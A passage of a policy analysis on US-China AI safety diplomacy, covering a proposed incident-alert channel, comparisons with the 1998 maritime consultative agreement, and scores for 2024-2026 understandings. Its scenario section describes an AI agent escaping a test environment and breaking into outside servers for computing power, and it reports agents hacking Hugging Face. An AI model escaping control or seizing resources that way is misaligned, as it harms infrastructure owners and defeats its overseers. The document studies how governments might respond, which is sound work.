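| **Testing advanced models** | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under voluntary agreements with companies; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | No dedicated agency; some institutes in a research network called CnAISDA |
| **Approving AI services** | No settled owner | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
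| **Cyber defence and intelligence** | National Security Agency and several civilian cyber offices | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| **Diplomacy** | State Department, with the Treasury leading the AI talks | Foreign ministry |
| **Military use** | Pentagon | People's Liberation Army |

CAISI knows the most about American models, but its position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its model evaluations. CnAISDA would make an awkward counterpart because it is a network of institutes and does not test models itself. China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but it cannot direct the cyberspace regulator, the security ministries or the army.

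Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department and CAISI with the Chinese foreign ministry and CAC. This is probably the best combination available, because the State Department already runs the US side of the system for exchanging nuclear notices with Russia, and CAC deals with Chinese developers and has a direct route to senior leaders. The arrangement is weakest for cyber incidents, where the intelligence agencies may know the most and be least willing to let others disclose it.

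A poor choice of delegates has already damaged one meeting, the Geneva talks of May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the disappointing talks on a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. Asia Society instead describes generalists on both sides and no institution with real technical capacity. On either account, the remedy is to send specialists along with the senior officials. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington to match the rank of whoever leads for China, since there were rumours in 2026 that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of Xi's closest aides.

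Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States. The R Street Institute objects that his department should not set technical norms for AI. Asia Society considers his closeness to Trump an advantage but expects his small staff to struggle with so many agencies. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said he had met China's science minister in September 2026, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Parallel contacts are useful in ordinary diplomacy, but in an emergency each side needs to know whom to call. In mid-November, public statements about the new AI incident channel still did not identify who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

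### An AI agent gets loose

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's ability to find software flaws. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into outside servers to get more computing power. Some of those servers schedule the cranes at a Chinese container port, and the port stops working. The first half of this scenario resembles real events. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

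**Detection.** The port's engineers notice the failure within minutes. They trace it to rented servers in Singapore but learn little from this about who is responsible. The company may know even less. Kartashov (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported that American models had attacked digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and that their developers were slow to find out. At sea, by contrast, a lookout on the bridge can usually see both the other ship and its flag.

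The victim of an incident will often notice it first, so each side has to be able to use the channel to ask about incidents as well as admit to them. CUES has a procedure for this, the call to an "unknown station". In the AI channel, a Chinese duty officer dealing with an intrusion would send Washington its times, network addresses and pattern and ask, without accusing anyone, whether anyone there recognises them.

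The company checks its logs, finds that the agent is missing and tells CAISI. The State Department then notifies the Chinese foreign ministry and CAC, explaining when the agent escaped, what kind of system it is, whether it is still running and how to block it. Similarly, the crew of a ship that has lost its steering hoists two black balls and follows up by radio.

China has little reason to believe a bare assurance that the incident was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Instructions for stopping the agent are much more convincing, because a deliberate attacker who sent them would be helping China end the attack. The notice should begin with these instructions.

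In its reply, China confirms that it has received the message, says which systems are down and sends back traces that may help the company find other copies of the agent. Ideally, it also says that it will not retaliate while the two sides work on the problem. The maritime equivalent is the exchange of intentions after first contact. If nobody replies, American officials will be unable to reach their Chinese counterparts, as Ambassador Prueher was at first after the EP-3 collision in April 2001.

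The reply matters because Beijing could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) warns that governments that distrust each other may have little time or information to tell the two apart. Xiao, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University, also points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the Hugging Face incident. The two countries may therefore be able to offer each other practical help as well as reassurance.

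Some weeks later, a technical subgroup meets with the company's engineers to review the incident. The delegates compare the two sides' timelines, identify the reasons for the delays and change the message format if it caused confusion. The MMCA delegations did this in Guam after the 2001 collision. The AI review would be harder because China would probably ask for compensation, and the company's lawyers would tell its engineers to say as little as possible. Keeping the talks confidential, as the MMCA does, would make it a little easier for the engineers to speak.

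### Where the comparison with the sea breaks down

The example assumed that somebody eventually found out whose agent it was, which may not happen in a real incident. A warship belongs to a government that answers for it, but almost all Chinese AI models are open-source, so anyone can download one, change it and run it without the developer's knowledge. If a criminal in Brazil used such a model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government and the model's developer might know no more about the attack than the hospital did.

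Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile attacks by either state out of the channel. But in the first few hours, it may not be known whether an incident is such an attack. It would be safer to let either side use the channel for any serious incident with an unknown cause, and to move the case elsewhere if the evidence points to a government. Both governments will keep spying on each other's networks, just as American surveillance flights have continued off China's coast. An AI agreement would have to leave the dispute over spying alone, as the Rules of Behavior memorandum did with the dispute over the EEZ.

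Private ownership of AI causes a different problem. Each navy can question its own crew after two warships nearly collide, but when an AI agent escapes, the logs and the people who can read them are usually at a company. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the notification system Washington had proposed lacked private-sector involvement. CAISI's agreements with American developers are voluntary, and Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped. They would start on the channel anyway, because waiting for mature domestic systems could take too long. That is reasonable, but Washington can't pass on a report it never received, so the channel will work only as well as domestic reporting does.

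The two countries also lack a common vocabulary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that experts in the institution's long-running unofficial talks with Tsinghua University found they needed a glossary of AI terms. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that, before the official talks of September 2026, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the delegations to start with basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

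The definition of a serious incident shows how far apart they could be. A Chinese standard described by the newsletter AI Safety in China has four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected services or data, business losses and social harm. Its examples include:

- large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, at the highest level
- a mass leak of sensitive personal data, at the next level down.

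Neither would necessarily meet Elmgren and Koh's test of endangering life or property. American officials were still working on their own categories. The presentation *AI Incident Response* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists possible incidents ranging from help with a bioweapon to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. An American who received a Chinese "Level 1" alert might therefore assume that a power grid was failing when the alert was a complaint about online rumours.

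Some AI terms are also much more political than the signals in CUES. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users. The two sides could begin with fields that have no political meaning, such as the time of the incident, the network addresses involved and whether the system is still running.

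The United States and China would also have to write the terms together. *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*, from AI Safety in China, reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports but says China won't accept risk frameworks that Washington defines by itself. China might therefore reject a finished American template even if it were technically better.

Finally, honest reporting is riskier with AI. A navy reveals little when it admits that a pilot flew too close, but a government that honestly reports an escaped agent shows a rival what the agent can do and which safeguards failed. Under an executive order of June 2026, American agencies are writing a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities, because a public threshold might reveal sensitive information. Officials who can't publish the threshold could hardly tell Beijing that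 a model had crossed it. They can avoid much of this problem by describing only the damage and the remedy in a notice, though the later review would then have less information.

In one important respect, however, AI accidents suit a safety agreement better than encounters at sea. Much of the danger at sea may be deliberate, but neither government gains when a company's AI agent escapes control and attacks whatever it can reach. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that a notification system would not require strategic trust because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. His argument applies only to real accidents, not to deliberate pressure.

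### Arguments over how far to go

The R Street Institute argues that the two governments should talk but sign nothing. It worries that an agreement could leave the side that keeps its word at a disadvantage. By the time Japan left the Washington naval system, the other navies had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. R Street fears that AI talks could lead to a similar outcome, especially if finance officials seek commitments to make a summit look successful.

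This is a good argument against signing limits but a much weaker one against signing an agreement to communicate. The MMCA is a signed agreement and has never restricted what either navy may build. R Street itself supports crisis channels. A signature can also help talks outlast the people who started them. Asia Society reports that the Geneva dialogue did not survive the change of administration in Washington, whereas the MMCA has survived five changes of president. The warning applies better to Ruhl's idea of announcing training runs, because each announcement would invite questions about how large the run was and whether it should go ahead.

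MacCarthy and Schonander propose something between a treaty and mere conversation. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and the other would copy whatever it found useful. Neither would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. This avoids R Street's trap, since a government that does only what it already thinks wise loses nothing when its rival cheats. But it also means neither side would adopt a burdensome precaution just because the other had agreed to.

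Chinese experts tend to start from the rivalry. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) applies John Herz's 1950 concept of the security dilemma, in which a state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less secure. For example, Washington restricts chip exports in the name of national security, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Xiao concluded that rebuilding basic trust was the only way forward. The two sides would identify subjects too sensitive for cooperation, avoid constantly adding to them, and keep official channels open during crises.

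The maritime record suggests that a modest agreement does not require trust, since the MMCA has operated for 28 years without much of it. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) also credits mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, for the survival of the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. By September 2026, Xiao seemed to have moved towards this view, proposing that the relevant agencies simply name emergency contacts for AI and build on that later.

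Xiao still wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. That would probably improve the atmosphere, but Washington could see it as a concession to get China to attend. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally worried. The Chinese government shows signs of worry too. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

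People who want stronger limits on AI have the opposite concern from R Street's, that a narrow channel would replace something better. Kimmel observes that a government may want talks in order to look responsible or delay binding rules, and a new hotline would give both presidents something to announce. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* calls for a more ambitious agenda, in which the two governments would discuss the speed of AI development itself. The MMCA gives some support to the concern about a narrow channel, because sixteen years passed between the agreement to hold talks and the first bilateral rules of conduct.

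GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical measures, and wider systems grew out of them. The Cold War fits this pattern less well, since some of its small measures came out of negotiations on larger treaties.

For now, there may be little productive dialogue for a narrow channel to displace. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve possible AI topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Thirteen people from one diplomat's contacts are a very small sample, and former negotiators may be too pessimistic about a technology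 that has begun to frighten both governments. But their answers suggest that refusing a hotline would not make a treaty more likely.

An incident dialogue might even help the people who want limits. They now have to argue from forecasts and from incidents that each country investigates separately. Companies would first have to hand over the logs of an escaped agent, but if American and Chinese specialists then reviewed the same logs, people arguing for limits could at least start from the same facts about what went wrong.

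## How the first US–China AI understandings have fared

American and Chinese leaders or officials have discussed AI on five notable occasions since May 2024, and according to press reports, most of these discussions produced some kind of understanding. None of the understandings limits what either country may build or provides for inspections. They are an early trial of the light approach, but a short one, since the newest was only about two weeks old in early December 2026.

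### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. Each government published its own polite account of the exchange. The American account said US officials had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese account said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. MMCA delegations also bring complaints that the other side rejects, but their agreement gives them a reason to meet again the next year. The Geneva delegations had no such arrangement, and no second round followed.

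Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing's account contained the same commitment. Both governments also said they wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima commitment required little change from Washington, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop". The American policy also covers actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. If an AI early-warning system wrongly reported a missile attack and a president ordered retaliation, both governments could still say they had kept the Lima commitment, because a human had made the decision.

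The presidents did not create a working group that could have taken up problems like this one. They also left "human control" undefined, and Biden left office two months later.

### The reported pact of May 2026

The Next Web reported that Donald Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, although some news aggregators reported that they signed an AI pact. The official documents support The Next Web. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the summit's results in detail, including the renewed listings of more than 400 American beef facilities, but does not mention AI. The administration would very likely have included a signed AI agreement in such a detailed list.

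That fact sheet gives only the American account. But when the two governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September, both presented them as new, and neither mentioned an earlier pact.

The presidents may still have discussed AI in Beijing in May. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) credits the May and September meetings jointly with producing an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. But the written commitments came in September.

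### The September dialogue and channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks on the channel left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving out export controls made sense because neither side could have conceded on them in a week. The Rules of Behavior memorandum left out the legal dispute over China's EEZ for the same reason.

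Trump did not sound ready to sign any agreement. On the Thursday of the visit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for keeping AI's development under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

The White House announced the results on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its list the next day, and the same list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' AI passages, which are three sentences each and nearly identical.

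| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| **Status of the dialogue** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| **Next meeting** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
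| **Incident channel** | "agreed to establish" it | "agree to establish" it |

The accounts agree on everything important except possibly the date. The difference in names is mostly minor, since "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. However, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text does not use it, and Beijing was still writing "AI" in November. The two governments have therefore started with different published names for the technology, even though they need a shared vocabulary for emergencies.

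Berkowitz also points out that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. This is not surprising, since the texts are shorter than almost any single article of the MMCA.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because the governments had already held one. On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the talks in New York as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese state television said Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides. The ministry apparently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva, or it meant only the first dialogue within the trade talks.

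The New York session took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, and the ministry expected the follow-up work to continue there. This arrangement has advantages because the trade talks had reached their eighth round and the leaders of both delegations have direct access to their presidents. But it also exposes the AI dialogue to tariff disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue along with the trade talks, much as it suspended the maritime talks in disputes over Taiwan.

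The summit's other security result was a promise that the two militaries would sign their crisis-communication memorandum. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. He saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. It may need this because it seems to depend on the two presidents personally. In Shenzhen two months later, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

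### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives his words. He described the agreement in two ways:

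- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different commitments. Some warships carry guns with an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. A strict reading of Bessent's broader sentence might rule out this mode, which neither navy is likely to give up. The narrower sentence would allow it, and would also allow an autonomous drone to find and destroy a single vehicle, as long as nobody classed the strike as a major operation.

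"Involved" is just as vague. It describes both an officer who approves every target and one who switches the system on in the morning and then leaves it unsupervised.

China's account contains neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi said the two countries should communicate about AI's safety risks and ensure that it stays under human control. It presents this as Xi's own appeal, which covers all AI, civilian and military. The same account records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so Chinese officials were willing to list agreements in it, but it lists none on AI.

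Voice of America reported that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent may have described accurately what the presidents said, but a commander who wanted to know what his government had promised could consult only Bessent's television interview. The Treasury has no authority over the armed forces, whereas the defence chiefs themselves signed the MMCA in 1998.

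Little has followed so far. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

The Lima commitment of 2024 is better than the Shenzhen understanding in almost every way that can be checked. It covers one decision, which only a handful of people in each country could make, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding is for now too vague for anyone to break, but it would do more if the two militaries carried it out, because AI is far more likely to choose a target in a conventional battle than to launch a nuclear missile.

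### Whether the channel and the dialogue are working

Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides had agreed to establish it. The next day EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described it as a plan. Its staff were still unnamed in mid-November, and accounts of the Shenzhen summit did not name them. As of early December, the channel most likely exists only as an agreement, with no published operators, procedures or threshold for an alert.

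Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers, and keeping them secret would do no harm. It would be more worrying if the hospital, port or AI company that first noticed an incident did not know which office in its own government to tell.

The November dialogue is harder to assess. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had given it a fairly substantial agenda: preventing misunderstandings between the two sides' systems, exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release, and discussing how to keep human judgement in command. He also expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue. A Chinese spokesperson had said in late September that Beijing was willing to continue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

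Yet the dialogue does not seem to have held any announced session in November. Xinhua's summit report mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel, and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards concerned what the presidents had agreed. The specialists may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation counted as the promised exchange. But an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran would have left little time to compare methods of testing AI models.

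For comparison, the presidents chartered the two countries' Board of Trade in May, and Ng reports that it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting and said that a working group on agriculture would follow soon.

Ten weeks is too soon to call the AI arrangements a failure. The Board of Trade and the MMCA each took six months to hold a first meeting. The AI dialogue looks worse mainly because both governments set a date for it.

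The understandings have been tested by at least some friction between the two countries. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China went ahead with the summit, and Xi still called for more communication about AI safety. The new restrictions may be why no dialogue session took place, but neither side has said so.

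Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects the unfinished tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce to be left to that meeting, but its report mentions no AI agreement in preparation. The presidents could easily name the channel's two offices and set a date for the dialogue there, since both would fit in about a paragraph of text.

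### How the understandings compare with the MMCA

The MMCA has five features that help officials keep an arrangement going: a written text, named offices, a schedule of meetings, a way to review cases and an exit clause. In the table, each feature earns one point, or half a point if it is only partly present. A text counts as written if both governments published it in matching words.

| | Written text | Named offices | Meeting schedule | Review of cases | Exit clause | Score |
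|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMCA, 1998** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| **Geneva talks, May 2024** | No | Partly: delegations, but no permanent contacts | No | No | No | ½ |
| **Nuclear statement, November 2024** | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| **Beijing summit, May 2026** | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| **Dialogue and channel, September 2026** | Yes | Partly: Bessent and He lead, but nobody named for the channel | Partly: one date | No | No | 2 |
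| **Shenzhen understanding, November 2026** | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |

The scores measure how much formal structure an arrangement has, not how much good it does. The MMCA would have scored 5 on the morning of the EP-3 collision, which it did not prevent. The nuclear statement scores 1, but if it ever made a president hesitate before automating a launch decision, it would have been worth more than all the others combined.

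Some of the missing features matter more than others. The lack of an exit clause matters little, because the understandings are non-binding and either side can simply stop. Named offices matter a great deal for an emergency channel, because someone has to be on duty when a message arrives. Without a review of cases, the two sides would have no set occasion to ask why a warning came late or went unanswered.

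The AI dialogue has no published equivalent of the MMCA's requirement to give written notice of an absence, so outsiders can't tell whether the two sides postponed the November session, replaced it with the summit or forgot about it.

The scores don't rise steadily over time either. The Shenzhen understanding has less to support it than the September texts, and the September texts made no visible use of Geneva, so the agreements don't appear to have prepared the way for one another as people who favour starting small often expect. Two American administrations have started more or less from scratch, whereas a routine annual meeting of mid-level officials would have given the second one something to build on.

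### Larger proposals and the American refusal of global rules

On 23 September, while Xi was arriving in Washington, the heads of two leading AI companies asked the UN Security Council for much more. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

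Washington and Beijing have in effect started with Amodei's last step, and only between themselves. This order is probably easier, because a government can send a warning without letting anyone inspect its laboratories, whereas a ban on AI-made biological weapons would be very hard to verify.

Amodei's first step shares one of the maritime agreements' strengths, because it is based on an existing rule. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons however a country develops them, so most governments would be promising little new. But the Soviet Union secretly kept developing such weapons after joining the convention, so Amodei is right to put verification next.

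Amodei's plan also differs from the maritime model in aiming for verification, since neither government seems to have wanted inspectors for the encounter agreements. If he expects small agreements to lead to verification, he will need a reason to think that AI will be different. One reason might be that governments fear AI more, since no close pass between two ships has ever threatened whole countries.

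Others at the Council were wary of the plan for different reasons. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that governments could use safety measures to deny technology to poorer countries. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI agents hacked his company, safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using those models against them. He thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. Roytburg adds that well-funded companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. These objections make a first agreement that "every country" will accept harder to find than Amodei suggests, though they don't show that he is wrong about the risks.

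Meanwhile, China has been gathering its own supporters. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

The US government rejects global rules for AI. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would refuse any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He repeated this position in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

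The gap Roytburg sees between this public position and Bessent's private diplomacy is narrower than it looks. Trump objects to rules that might hold back American companies, which a channel for reporting accidents would not do. The US Navy has long taken a similar position at sea, where it wants safety rules but won't give up its patrols.

Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing models before release is the agenda item most likely to lead to new guardrails, which Trump told reporters in September he was reluctant to add. If American and Chinese specialists agreed on what a good test looked like, people in both countries would soon ask why a company had released a model that failed it. Trump may not mind the exchange, since each government would still decide for itself what to require.
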